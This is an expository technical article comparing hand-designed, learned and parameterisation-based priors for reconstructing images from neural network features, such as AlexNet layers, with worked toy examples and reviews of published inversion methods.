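# Learned and hand-designed priors in reconstructing images from neural network features

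## Why reconstructing an image from features needs a prior

Feature inversion is the task of finding an image from its *features*, the numbers that a neural network or some other fixed function computed for it. The function is called the *encoder*, and any image that it maps to the given features is a *pre-image* of them. Features usually have a great many pre-images, so a method that returns a single image needs an assumption about what images look like, called a *prior*. A prior can be hand-designed, such as a rule that neighbouring pixels are similar, or learned by a model from a training set of images.

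People invert features to find out what a classifier retains from a photograph, or to turn recordings of brain activity into pictures. Researchers inverted small networks as early as 1986, and *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2014) applied the idea to the large image classifiers of the 2010s.

### What the features leave out

Much of the research uses AlexNet, a network that Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published in 2012 to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. It has eight layers, each taking the previous layer's output as input. The convolutional layers, conv1 to conv5, slide small filters across the picture and set negative responses to zero. After conv1, conv2 and conv5, the network also pools, keeping only the largest response in each small window. The fully connected layers, fc6 to fc8, combine responses from the whole picture,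 and fc8 outputs one score per category.

An input image has 227 × 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. The output sizes below include any pooling and come from *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2015). The patch widths come from Mahendran and Vedaldi.

| Layer | Output size | Numbers in the output | Width of the image patch behind one number |
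|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 27 × 27 × 96 | 69,984 | 19 pixels |
| conv2 | 13 × 13 × 256 | 43,264 | 67 pixels |
| conv3 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 99 pixels |
| conv4 | 13 × 13 × 384 | 64,896 | 131 pixels |
| conv5 | 6 × 6 × 256 | 9,216 | 195 pixels |
| fc6 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc7 | 4,096 | 4,096 | whole image |
| fc8 | 1,000 | 1,000 | whole image |

All of these outputs are smaller than the image. A continuous function such as AlexNet cannot map 154,587 freely varying numbers to fewer numbers without giving some different images the same output. AlexNet also loses information when it sets negative responses to zero, which erases how negative they were, and when it pools, which erases the smaller responses in a window and the position of the largest.

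An encoder is *invariant* to a change in the image if the change doesn't affect the features. Some invariance is useful to a classifier, since a dog is still a dog in different light. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* that if two images produce the same activations at one layer of a feedforward network, they also do so at every later layer, so invariance can only accumulate. How much image information the features lose also depends on the training task. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) compared two related families of encoders, SigLIP and SigLIP2, that differ only in their training objective. Encoders pre-trained on image-based tasks kept significantly more image information than those trained by contrastive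 learning, which in SigLIP's case means matching pictures to captions.

Feather and colleagues inverted features with essentially no prior. They started from white noise and adjusted it by gradient descent until its activations at a chosen layer matched those of a natural photograph. They then asked people to sort the resulting images into 16 categories. For the ten standard visual networks they tested, people's accuracy fell at later layers and was close to chance at the latest ones, while the networks still assigned the images to the original category. Poor optimisation does not explain this, because the activations generally matched well, often with correlations close to 1, and the remaining differences in match quality did not predict which images people could recognise.

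Feather and colleagues left out the prior because it makes the pictures look more natural, which masks how far the encoder's invariances differ from human ones. When they added regularisation, recognition improved somewhat but remained incomplete. The concern about masking is a fair objection to priors when the encoder is the object of study, but it has less force when the aim is to recover the photograph.

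The need for a prior varies a good deal with the layer, and early layers can leave much less of the image undetermined. In *Readout Representation*, Onoo, Nagano and Kamitani (2025) added noise to the features of 64 photographs and then inverted them. In the lower layers of VGG19, a deeper network than AlexNet, they recovered the images almost exactly even after the noise had moved the features by a correlation distance (one minus the correlation) of 0.7. They used an untrained network as a prior to stabilize these inversions, but report that the findings also hold without it.

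### The objective, and what Bayes' rule makes of it

Write Φ for the encoder and φ₀ for the given features. Most methods that search for an image minimise some version of

‖Φ(x) − φ₀‖² + λR(x)

over images x. The left-hand term is the feature-matching loss, which is zero for any exact pre-image. R(x) is the prior in the form of a penalty, low for images that the prior treats as plausible; a common choice is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. The weight λ sets how much mismatch in the features one accepts in return for a more plausible picture. Some papers put the weight on the loss instead, as Mahendran and Vedaldi (2015), in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images*, do with a constant C, so that a large C there means a weak prior.

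Bayes' rule gives the same expression. Let p(x) be the probability of an image before anyone has looked at its features, and suppose that φ₀ equals Φ(x) plus Gaussian noise of variance σ². The probability of the image given the features is then proportional to p(φ₀|x) p(x). Its negative logarithm is

‖Φ(x) − φ₀‖² / (2σ²) − log p(x) + a constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the objective above, with R(x) = −log p(x) and λ = 2σ². The minimiser is the most probable image given the features. As the noise in the features approaches zero, so does λ, and the prior serves only to select among images that match the features exactly.

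This interpretation shouldn't be taken too literally for hand-designed penalties. For example, a smoothness penalty corresponds to a distribution in which a blank image is the most likely, which is not a realistic assumption about photographs.

For a learned prior, p(x) comes from a generative model. Asim, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Invertible generative models for inverse problems*, trained one on photographs of faces and used it where the "encoder" is only a matrix A that takes linear measurements of the picture. Minimising over pixels proved hard in practice. They searched instead over the model's code z, the list of numbers that the model G turns into an image, and for removing noise they minimised

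‖AG(z) − y‖² + γ‖z‖²

where y stands for the measurements. The model turns normally distributed codes into images, so a short code is a likely one, and ‖z‖² can stand in for −log p(x). On 50 noisy test faces the quality of the result rose as they increased γ and then fell again. With γ too low the method reproduced the noise, and with γ too high it no longer fitted the data closely enough.

A trained decoder is a network that maps features directly to an image, without searching for one at test time. If it is trained to minimise squared error in pixels, its ideal output is the average of all the images that could have produced the features (the expected pre-image), which may itself be an improbable image.

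### Matching the features or matching the image

*Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (Dosovitskiy and Brox, 2016) formally defines two kinds of inverse for an encoder Φ. A *right inverse* takes features φ and returns an image with those features, so that Φ(Φ_R⁻¹(φ)) ≈ φ. A *left inverse* takes the features of an image x and returns x itself, so that Φ_L⁻¹(Φ(x)) ≈ x. When many images share a feature vector, there are many right inverses, and all of them satisfy the definition equally well. No exact left inverse exists in that case, because one output cannot equal several different originals. A method can only come close to the originals on average, and which images it reconstructs well depends on the prior.

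Each goal has its own error measure. *Feature-space error* is the distance between the features of the reconstruction and the given features. *Image-space error* is the distance in pixels between the reconstruction and the original. One method can have the lower feature-space error while another has the lower image-space error. For AlexNet's fc6, Dosovitskiy and Brox report that the gradient-descent method of Mahendran and Vedaldi has an error of 19% in feature space and 80% in image space, where a randomly drawn test image scores 100%. A decoder that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained only to reduce pixel error scored 79% in feature space and 46% in image space. Which inversion is better depends on the goal. Mahendran and Vedaldi wanted images that differ from the original but still have its features, because such images show what the encoder ignores. A large image-space error does no harm for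 that purpose.

Pixel error can also be a poor measure of how similar two images look. Dosovitskiy and Brox give the example of black and white zebra stripes. Shifting the pattern by one stripe makes every pixel wrong, although the picture looks much the same. A uniform grey image has half the Euclidean error.

Percentages from different papers are often not comparable, because the authors divide by different things:

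- In their 2014 paper Mahendran and Vedaldi divide the feature distance by the average distance between the features of their test images.
- In their 2015 paper they divide the squared distance by the squared length of the target feature vector.
- Dosovitskiy and Brox divide image distance by the average distance between test images.
- Onoo and colleagues use correlation distance in both spaces, which ignores uniform changes in brightness and contrast.

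The choice of error measure affects the results for HOG, a hand-designed description of the edge directions in each small cell of a picture. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared their method with HOGgle, an earlier technique for inverting HOG, on the same 100 photographs in 2014 and 2015. HOGgle's feature-space error was 66.2% in the first paper and 60.1% in the second. Their own method's error rose from 28.1% to 36.6%, but they had also changed their penalties between the papers, so the error measure may not account for all of that change. When Dosovitskiy and Brox measured error in image space, the two methods performed about equally, with 0.61 for HOGgle and 0.63 for Mahendran and Vedaldi.

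### A two-pixel example

A two-pixel image shows how the choice of prior determines the answer. Suppose the feature is the larger of the two pixel values, as in max pooling over a window of two, and that it equals 8. Then (8, 0), (8, 5), (3, 8) and infinitely many other images are pre-images. Suppose also that 70% of the training images with this feature are (8, 2) and 30% are (2, 8).

Without a prior, gradient descent on the feature loss changes only the larger pixel, because the smaller one has no effect on the feature. A search that starts at (1, 3) ends at (1, 8), and the 1 is left over from the starting point.

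A smoothness penalty on the difference between the pixels gives (8, 8), which matches the feature and has two equal pixels. A decoder trained on squared error returns the average of the training images, whose first pixel is 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 and second pixel is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.8. A generator that can produce only the training images gives (8, 2) when it is used to pick the most likely one.

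The score for each is the squared error summed over both pixels and averaged over the test images. The decoder's error is 6.48 when the original is (8, 2) and 35.28 when it is (2, 8), so its expected error is 0.7 × 6.48 + 0.3 × 35.28 = 15.12. The table adds two other sets of test images, which also all have the feature value 8.

| Prior | Output | Feature of the output | Error, test images as in training | Error, 30% (8, 2) and 70% (2, 8) | Error, every image (8, 8) |
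|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty | (8, 8) | 8 | 36 | 36 | 0 |
| Decoder | (6.2, 3.8) | 6.2 | 15.12 | 26.64 | 20.88 |
| Generator, likeliest image | (8, 2) | 8 | 21.6 | 50.4 | 36 |

On images like those in training, no fixed output can have a lower expected error than the decoder's 15.12. But the decoder's output no longer has the feature value 8, so it is not a pre-image, and it resembles neither training image. The generator's output is always a true pre-image. It is identical to the original 70% of the time and a mirror image of it the other 30%, when the mistake can't be detected from the output. Drawing one of the two training images at random, with probabilities of 70% and 30%, would also always return a true pre-image, with an expected error of 30.24.

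A prior's *bias* is the direction in which it pulls the parts of the result that the features don't determine. A smoothness prior removes contrast, and the generator puts the bright pixel on the left. Some bias is unavoidable because the features alone don't determine the second pixel, and a bias that suits the images lowers the error.

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the images that a prior was learned from and the images to be reconstructed. The last two columns show a mild case, where only the proportions change, and a severe case, where every image is flat. In the mild case, the generator does worse than smoothness, but the decoder still does better. In the severe case, smoothness is perfect and both learned priors fail. A hand-designed prior has no training set from which the test images could differ, but it still suits some images better than others. Smoothness is off by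 36 on every image of the kind the other two priors learned from.

*Flexibility* is the range of images that a method can return given suitable features. With a second feature, the encoder outputs both pixel values. If the image is (8, 5), a smoothness penalty with weight 0.1 on the squared difference gives (7.75, 5.25), with a squared error of 0.125, and a smaller weight reduces the error further. The generator can produce only (8, 2) or (2, 8), so it returns (8, 2), with a squared error of 9, and adding more features would not reduce that error.

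Asim and colleagues observed the same pattern with real faces. They trained several generative models on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which beards, glasses and darker skin are uncommon, and reconstructed faces from random linear measurements of their pixels. Reconstructions from the generators with short codes soon stopped improving with more measurements. One of these generators removed a man's glasses and beard, and another failed completely to represent darker skin tones. An invertible model, which has as many code values as the image has pixel values and so can produce any image, preserved these attributes. It was also more accurate over a wide range of measurement counts, both on held-out CelebA faces and on faces from a more varied collection. A learned prior can therefore be flexible too. Random linear measurements are a far simpler encoder than AlexNet, so the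 size of these differences may not carry over to features such as fc7.

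## Inversion by gradient descent with a smoothness penalty

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) were the first to use a hand-designed prior to invert deep networks, as earlier inversions of neural networks used no prior on images. Their prior penalises extreme pixel values and differences between neighbouring pixels.

### The objective and its two penalties

The method looks for the image x that minimises

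‖Φ(σx) − φ₀‖² / ‖φ₀‖² + λ_α R_α(x) + λ_V R_V(x)

The first term is the feature-matching loss, divided by the squared length of the target features. Activations can be much larger at one layer than at another, and the division keeps the loss near the solution between 0 and 1 at every layer. The constant σ is the average length of a photograph's pixel vector. It lets x have a length of about one while the network still receives pixel values in the range of its training images.

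R_α is the *α-norm*, the sum of |xᵢ|^α over all pixel values after subtracting the mean, with α = 6. Doubling one of these values multiplies its contribution by 2⁶ = 64, so the penalty hardly affects ordinary pixels but becomes very large for extreme ones. The features alone may not rule out extreme values, because AlexNet normalises its activations, so changing the contrast of the whole image has little effect on the output.

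R_V is the smoothness penalty. With i and j numbering the rows and columns of the image, it is

R_V(x) = Σ ((x_{i,j+1} − x_{i,j})² + (x_{i+1,j} − x_{i,j})²)^{β/2}

added up over the three colour channels. With β = 1 it is total variation.

### Why total variation leaves spikes

With β = 1, Mahendran and Vedaldi found isolated dots, which they call spikes, in their reconstructions. AlexNet subsamples the image, so its features constrain the pixels at the sampled positions more than those in between. The spikes appear at the sampled positions.

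Suppose the features require one pixel to have the value 10, and leave its surroundings free to be 0. The image can contain a single bright pixel, or a small hump in which the four nearest neighbours rise to 2.5. The formula gives these costs:

| Shape | Cost with β = 1 | Cost with β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One pixel at 10, the rest at 0 | 34.1 | 400 |
| One pixel at 10, four neighbours at 2.5 | 47.0 | 300 |

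With β = 1, the spike has a lower penalty than the hump. The penalty for a raised patch is roughly its height times its perimeter, so the smallest patch has the lowest penalty. With β = 2, one large difference adds more to the penalty than several small ones, so the hump has the lower penalty.

The same property blurs edges. Suppose a row of pixels has to rise from 0 to 10. With β = 1, the penalty is 10 whether the row rises in a single jump of 10 or in five steps of 2, so it favors neither sharp nor gradual edges. With β = 2, the penalty is 100 for the jump and 20 for the five steps. The penalty therefore spreads out every edge, including the real ones, and the picture looks washed out.

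Mahendran and Vedaldi chose β = 2 and accepted the blur. They note that exponents below 1 often better match the differences between neighbouring pixels in real photographs, but make the spikes worse. They therefore gave up some realism for an exponent that works better with a subsampling encoder. In a footnote to their 2015 paper, they add that with β = 2 the penalty is really a quadratic norm, although it is still called total variation.

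### The descent from random noise

The search starts from an image of random noise. Each step uses backpropagation to compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every pixel, then changes the image in the opposite direction. Each update also includes momentum, which adds 0.9 of the previous update. After a few hundred steps the learning rate drops tenfold, and this continues until the image stops changing.

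The search starts from noise, so the features are its only source of information about the original photograph. The objective has many local minima, so starting from a different noise image usually leads to a different reconstruction. Mahendran and Vedaldi therefore compare several reconstructions from the same features.

### HOGgle and the test on HOG

HOG already had an inversion method with a learned prior, now known as HOGgle. In *Inverting and Visualizing Features for Object Detection*, Vondrick, Khosla and colleagues (2012) had first tried gradient descent on the feature loss, estimating the derivatives numerically. This worked poorly, and they suspected that HOG was too sensitive to noise and that the loss had too many local minima.

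They turned to a *paired dictionary* of roughly 1,000 small pictures and their matching HOG patterns, learned from about a million samples. To invert a HOG description, they wrote it as a weighted sum of a few of these patterns and added up the corresponding pictures with the same weights. The dictionary covers only 5 × 5 HOG cells, so they inverted larger descriptions in overlapping pieces and averaged the results.

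A dictionary trained on colour pictures often gave grass and sky the right colours, although HOG doesn't explicitly encode colour. It gave man-made objects arbitrary colours. All of the colour came from the prior, and the colours were right where an object's texture predicts its colour.

Vondrick and colleagues found that HOGgle's images had an average pixel correlation of 0.637 with the originals, below the 0.671 of a simpler method that averages photographs with similar HOG features. But people who had to name the object from 20 categories were right 38% of the time with HOGgle and 28% with the averages, compared with 5% for guessing. *Visualizing Object Detection Features* (2015), a later paper on the same technique, reports that fine detail remained a weakness of the dictionary.

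Mahendran and Vedaldi rewrote HOG as a small convolutional network, so that backpropagation could compute its derivatives exactly. With a smoothness weight of 5, they reached the 28% feature-space error given earlier, compared with 66% for HOGgle. The search took about 60 seconds per image, while HOGgle took two or three seconds on the same processor.

Vondrick and colleagues had also tested a direct search over combinations of image patterns derived from photographs, and it did no better than HOGgle. Mahendran and Vedaldi credit their improvement to the choice of penalty and the exact derivatives, but they don't report how much each contributed. The measure also favoured their method, which directly minimises the distance between features, whereas HOGgle never computes the HOG features of its own output. Their method had no advantage when error was measured in image space.

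A second comparison in the same experiment changes the encoder but keeps the penalties and their weights the same, so the prior can't account for differences in error or detail. Standard HOG assigns each edge to a single direction. When it was allowed to divide an edge between two adjacent directions, the error fell from 28% to 11%. Dense SIFT, another hand-designed description of edges, also had an error of 11%, but its reconstructions were much more detailed. Mahendran and Vedaldi attribute the difference in detail to HOG's heavier normalisation, which discards more of the image.

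### The results for AlexNet

Mahendran and Vedaldi then inverted every stage of AlexNet for 100 photographs, using three weights for the smoothness penalty. The table gives the average feature-space error for the main layers, before negative responses are set to zero and before pooling. Bold marks the error at the weight they chose for each layer.

| Layer | Weight 0.5 | Weight 5 | Weight 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
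| conv1 | **10.0%** | 20.2% | 40.8% |
| conv2 | **12.4%** | 20.0% | 39.7% |
| conv3 | 14.5% | **14.4%** | 25.6% |
| conv4 | 14.9% | **13.3%** | 23.3% |
| conv5 | 12.6% | 15.4% | **25.7%** |
| fc6 | 12.4% | 14.2% | **18.6%** |
| fc7 | 12.8% | 15.4% | **17.1%** |
| fc8 | 5.3% | 5.9% | **8.5%** |

At conv1, the error quadruples as the penalty's weight rises from 0.5 to 50. The features there describe fine texture almost completely, so an image that is too smooth cannot match them. At fc8, the error stays below 9% because some smooth images produce nearly the right scores.

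In the conv4 row, the error is higher with the weakest penalty (14.9%) than with the middle one (13.3%). If the search always found the best image, a weaker penalty could never make the match worse. Some smoothing probably helps the descent avoid poor local minima, so the penalty affects how well the search works as well as which image is optimal.

With a much weaker penalty, inversions of fc8 match the features very accurately but look almost nothing like photographs; high-frequency noise dominates them. AlexNet therefore assigns nearly the same 1,000 class scores to a photograph of a flamingo and to a pattern in which a person would struggle to recognize anything. Mahendran and Vedaldi call such patterns non-natural confounders.

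This fits earlier work by Szegedy and colleagues, who changed a network's predicted class by adding noise too faint for people to notice. A classifier is trained only on photographs, so its training does not determine the features of images that look nothing like photographs. Low feature-space error is therefore weak evidence of a good reconstruction at these layers. This is also a reason to use a prior even when studying the encoder itself, since people apply classifiers to photographs and are usually less interested in how they respond to noise.

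With the strong penalty, reconstructions from the deep layers are recognisable but scrambled. Those from fc6 and fc7 combine parts that are similar but not identical to those of the original. For the flamingo, reconstructions from the last layers show several copies of the bird or its parts, at different positions and sizes. The network represents these pictures and the original almost identically, which shows that the position and number of objects have little effect on its final layers.

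### How much of the picture comes from the features

Gradient descent with a smoothness penalty needs no training set, only a few summary statistics such as σ and the average ImageNet image, which Mahendran and Vedaldi add back before display. It also works for any encoder with computable derivatives, whereas HOGgle has to learn a new dictionary for each type of feature.

*Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* claims a further advantage for interpretation. Because the search starts from noise and uses only a generic prior, the paper says the method "captures only the information contained in the representation itself". A learned prior can insert a plausible object that the features don't specify, whereas a smoothness penalty can't because it has no information about objects.

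The way they set the penalty weight makes this claim harder to accept in full. They used 0.5 for the first six stages of the network, 5 for the next six and 50 for the last eight. They chose these weights partly by error and partly by eye, and say they preferred judging by eye to tuning on the errors because they wanted visually meaningful images. For all eight stages from conv5 onwards, the chosen weight has the highest error of the three. At conv5 its error is 25.7%, while another of the weights gives 12.6%.

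They describe the reconstructions as increasingly fuzzy from layer to layer, and infer from the lack of detail in the deepest ones that the network retains only a sketch of the objects. But the smoothness weight increases a hundredfold over the same layers, and a stronger smoothness penalty also removes detail, so some of the fuzziness must come from the prior. Comparing the sharpness of reconstructions from all layers at a single weight would separate the two causes. The errors in the table can't do that because they are computed on features and don't measure sharpness.

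The claim is much stronger for colours and objects. Many of the reconstructions have large green areas, and in the published version of the paper Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether the prior caused them. The penalty treats all colour channels equally. When they gradually removed it, noise came to dominate the picture but the green remained. They saw the same thing with ten more photographs that had no green patches, and with a second network trained to recognise places. This rules out the smoothness penalty as the cause, but does not show what in the networks or their training produces the green.

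The random starting image also affects the reconstruction, as it did in the two-pixel example. If two reconstructions from the same features show the flamingo's head in different places, the features did not determine its position.

The prior can also affect conclusions about which pixels a layer responds to. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed images from only the central 5 × 5 positions of each convolutional layer. The penalty tends to blank out areas that don't influence these features. In some cases the remaining picture was much smaller than the area connected to the features, and Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the network effectively uses only part of that area. This is plausible, but the penalty also suppresses pixels with a weak influence, so the size of the remaining picture depends partly on the penalty's weight.

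The objects and colours in these pictures come from the features, but their sharpness depends heavily on the penalty. The penalty also determines whether a person can recognise anything in them. With different penalties, the same fc8 features yield either flamingo parts or noise.

### What the longer paper changed

In 2015 Mahendran and Vedaldi published an extended version that revised the method and checked the reconstructions more thoroughly.

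| | 2014 paper | 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Trade-off | Weight of 0.5, 5 or 50 on the smoothness penalty | Weight C of 1, 20, 100 or 300 on the feature loss |
| Pixel range | α-norm on each colour value | α-norm on each pixel's colour vector, and a hard limit at twice the typical length |
| Jitter | None | Small random shift of the image at every step |
| Descent | Momentum with a learning rate that drops tenfold | Step size adapted to each pixel, 300 steps with jitter and 50 without |
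| Networks | AlexNet | AlexNet, VGG-M and the much deeper VGG-VD-16 |

The idea of jitter, or shifting the image during optimization, comes from Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, who used it at Google to produce dream-like images from a network. Each shift changes which pixels fall on the positions that the network samples, so over many steps the gradient reaches all pixels more evenly and the pictures become crisper.

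The weight still depends on the layer. For AlexNet they set C to 300 for the early layers and lowered it in stages to 1 for the fully connected ones, so the prior is again strongest at the end of the network. This time they tested whether that choice helps people, by showing thirteen participants unfamiliar with this research pairs of inversions of the same photograph with different amounts of regularisation and asking which one's content was easier to understand. Participants preferred at least a little regularisation at all four layers tested, and strong regularisation at the deepest. This is good evidence that the prior makes the pictures more legible, but participants didn't judge whether the pictures were faithful to the originals.

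Mahendran and Vedaldi also checked how much the error depends on the random starting image, since differences between reconstructions are informative about the encoder only if all of them match the features about equally well. They inverted 24 photographs from 24 starting points each. The error varied little, with a standard deviation of about 0.02 or less, except when C was 1. They use C = 1 for the deepest layers, where the reconstructions differ most, so some of those differences may come from searches that ended in worse minima.

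For these layers they rely on a weaker test, checking whether the network assigns the reconstruction to the same class as the original. With a suitable C for each layer, it did so more than 80% of the time in most cases. Even very odd-looking inversions usually kept their class.

The comparison between networks is easier to interpret because all of them had the same prior at the fully connected layers. Inversions from VGG-VD-16 tended to magnify the subject. A monkey's eye came out about 20% larger than in the photograph, and the patches in an abstract painting about 70% larger. Inversions from the other two networks showed less of this effect under the same smoothness penalty, so the difference most likely comes from the encoder.

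### Total variation in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use total variation to invert features, usually together with other regularisers. In *Hypersolid*, Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo (2026) used it to examine an image encoder they had trained without labels. They started from a 28 × 28 pixel canvas and enlarged it in stages to 224 × 224, with 4,000 steps at each size. Their penalty, a form of total variation with β = 1, sums the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels. They also shifted the image randomly by up to 32 pixels and blurred it slightly every 50 steps.

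Rodríguez-Betancourt and Casasola-Murillo's inversion of a photograph of a ship had a red funnel that was missing from the original. For DINO, another encoder trained without labels, the same procedure put a boat in the sky. They suggest that their encoder may give very similar features to many related images, such as boats with and without funnels, but caution that they looked at only a few samples. The hand-designed prior makes their explanation more credible. A generator trained on photographs could have added the funnel because it had learned what boats look like, but a smoothness penalty contains no information about boats and penalises the edges that a funnel adds.

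Total variation is also common in related tasks that do not reconstruct an image from its own features. *Patch Rebirth* (2025) combines it with a classification loss to synthesise images of a given class from vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. *On the Separation of Human and AI-Generated Images in CLIP Embedding Space* (2026) combines it with a penalty on high frequencies when altering photographs to visualise the main directions in the features of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions.

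Other recent inversion work, like that of Onoo and colleagues, uses an untrained network in place of the penalty, so the prior lies in how the method represents the image. *Laminating Representation Autoencoders for Efficient Diffusion* (2026) applies this to DINOv2, a successor to DINO. Inverting the encoder's single summary vector recovered a dog's texture but not its pose or position.

Shu (2026), in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion*, objects to the whole approach because the starting point, penalty and search path determine which pre-image it returns. In Shu's comparison, searches from three starting points produced images that matched the features about equally well but only weakly resembled the original photograph.

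Shu proposes running the original photograph through the network, then tracing the chosen feature back towards the pixels using the network's derivatives at that photograph. At each stage, a linear map fitted beforehand on other images corrects the result. The method takes a single backward pass and has no explicit image prior, but it still relies on a learned assumption because the fitted maps depend on the statistics of the calibration images. It also requires the original photograph, so it can show what a network extracts from a picture someone already has, but it can't be used when only the features are available.

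## Priors that come from how the image is parameterised

A hand-designed prior can come from how the image is parameterised instead of from a penalty. The method writes the image as x = g(θ), where θ is a list of numbers and g is a rule that turns them into pixels, and searches for the θ with the lowest feature-matching loss. Some choices of g can produce only certain images, so the search can't return any others. Even when g can produce any image, gradient descent reaches some images much sooner than others. When many images match the features, the search tends to end at one it could reach quickly.

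### How the coordinates change the descent

Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the pixels of the image g(θ) with respect to θ, and let ∇L be the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. A small gradient step of size η changes θ by −ηJᵀ∇L, so it changes the image by about −ηJJᵀ∇L. When θ is the pixels themselves, JJᵀ is the identity matrix, and a pixel that has no effect on the features never changes. With a different g, such a pixel can change because it shares parameters with neighbours that affect the loss.

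In the two-pixel example, the feature was the larger pixel value, the target was 8, and a search over pixels from (1, 3) ended at (1, 8). Now write the image as

x₁ = 2a + b, x₂ = 2a − b

These are the Fourier coordinates of a two-pixel image. The low-frequency coordinate a sets the average brightness, and the high-frequency coordinate b sets the difference between the pixels. Because of the factor of 2, changing a affects each pixel twice as much as changing b by the same amount. The derivatives of x₂ are 2 with respect to a and −1 with respect to b, so gradient descent adds 2 to a for every 1 it subtracts from b. This raises the first pixel by 3 and the second by 5, and gradient descent ends at (4, 8). The first pixel has become brighter although the feature doesn't depend on it and the objective contains no penalty.

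The scaling causes this. Without the factor of 2, plain gradient descent follows the same path as it does in pixel space and ends at (1, 8).

A change of coordinates also differs from a penalty when the features determine the whole image, because it does not change the final result. If the encoder outputs both pixel values and they are (8, 5), the search over a and b eventually reaches (8, 5) exactly, while the smoothness penalty gave (7.75, 5.25). The coordinates do affect the images the search passes through. The error in average brightness shrinks about four times as fast as the error in the difference, so a search that starts from a flat image and stops early returns too little contrast.

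### An untrained network as the prior

Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), in *Deep Image Prior*, used a convolutional network with random weights as g. Vedaldi had co-developed the inversion method with the smoothness penalty. The procedure for inverting features is:

1. Fill an array z with random noise and keep it fixed. It has the same height and width as the image, and usually 32 channels.
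2. Give the network f random weights θ. The default network has about two million of them and an hourglass shape: it shrinks its input in stages and then enlarges it again.
3. Compute the image x = f_θ(z), run the encoder on it and compare the result with the target features.
4. Use backpropagation to update θ, leaving z and the encoder unchanged.
5. Repeat for a set number of steps and return the last image.

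The network never receives any other image, so every new target requires a new fit, which took several minutes on a graphics processor.

A convolutional network with two million weights can fit almost any image, including noise, but it can still act as a prior because it fits some images much faster than others. Ulyanov and colleagues fitted such a network directly to the pixels of four targets: a photograph, the same photograph with added noise, the photograph with its pixels shuffled, and pure noise. The error fell much faster for the first two. A convolutional network applies the same filters at every position, so changing one weight changes many pixels in related ways, and a target without such regularities takes far more steps to fit.

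Some of this structure is present before any fitting. Ulyanov and colleagues found that networks with random weights produced patches of similar colour, and that the patches were larger in deeper networks. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Deep Image Prior* (2019) also describes the outputs as smooth, and derives how strongly pixels at different positions vary together.

The number of steps matters most when the target contains errors. When fitted to a heavily compressed JPEG, the network had recovered most of the picture without the blocky artefacts after 2,400 steps, but by 50,000 steps it had reproduced the artefacts too. Exact features contain no such errors, so the prior mainly steers the search towards some of the images that produce them.

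Shrinking a photograph is a simple form of encoding, so super-resolution, which recovers the photograph from the shrunken copy, allows a numerical comparison of the untrained network with other priors. The *Deep Image Prior Supplementary Material* lists scores for five standard test images shrunk to a quarter of their original width and height. The average is 26.6 decibels for a search over pixels with no prior, 28.9 with a total variation penalty, 29.9 with the untrained network and 32.1 for SRResNet, a network trained on photographs. Higher is better, and a gain of three decibels halves the squared error. The untrained network scored 1.0 decibel higher than total variation, and SRResNet scored 2.2 decibels higher than the untrained network.

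Ulyanov and colleagues inverted every AlexNet layer from conv1 to fc8, running 3,100 steps for each, and compared the results with total-variation inversions and with the output of Dosovitskiy and Brox's trained decoder. The untrained network gave much clearer images than total variation, especially at fc6 and fc7, where its images were often still interpretable but the total-variation images were noisy. Ulyanov and colleagues also judged its images more informative than the decoder's, which tended towards an average, as expected after training on squared error.

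This experiment is weaker evidence than the super-resolution scores, because Ulyanov and colleagues compared the pictures by eye and reported no feature-space or image-space errors. Still, like a smoothness penalty, an untrained network contains no information about objects, so an object that people can recognise in its fc6 inversion very probably comes from the features. Texture is less certain to come from them, because the same kind of network extended surrounding textures when it filled holes in photographs, and it could do the same where AlexNet's features leave a region undetermined.

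### Fourier coordinates and fixed magnitudes

Much of the later work on image coordinates comes from *activation maximisation*, which synthesises an image that strongly excites a chosen neuron. It uses the same kind of search as feature inversion but has no original image to recover. Without a prior, this search also usually ends in high-frequency patterns. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, attribute these patterns partly to pooling and to convolutions that skip positions, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient.

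"Feature Visualization" (Olah et al., 2017) searches over Fourier coefficients, which describe a picture as a sum of waves. Low frequencies carry most of the energy in photographs, so the method scales the coefficients to give all frequencies equal energy. A step in a low-frequency coefficient then changes the picture more than the same step in a high-frequency one. The method also measures how the colour channels vary together in the training photographs and uses coordinates that remove this correlation. During the search, it applies small random shifts (jitter), rescaling and rotation to the image, so that a pattern which excites the neuron only in one exact position gains little.

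Olah and colleagues couldn't tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also change where it ends. Their searches kept improving as they exponentially increased the number of steps, which suggests slow progress towards the same optimum. But the coordinates seemed to reduce high-frequency patterns with every other regulariser switched off. Both can be true, since in the two-pixel example the coordinates changed the endpoint when the feature left one pixel free, but not when the features determined both pixels.

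Scaling slows the growth of high frequencies but does not cap it, and this was not enough on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023), Fel, Boissin and colleagues used Olah and colleagues' coordinates to synthesise images for all 1,000 classes of a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more high-frequency energy than real photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this with older networks such as VGG.

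MACO separates each Fourier coefficient into a magnitude, which is the strength of the wave, and a phase, which sets where its peaks fall. It fixes each magnitude at its average over the photographs in ImageNet and searches only over the phases. This choice is based on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended much more on phase than on magnitude.

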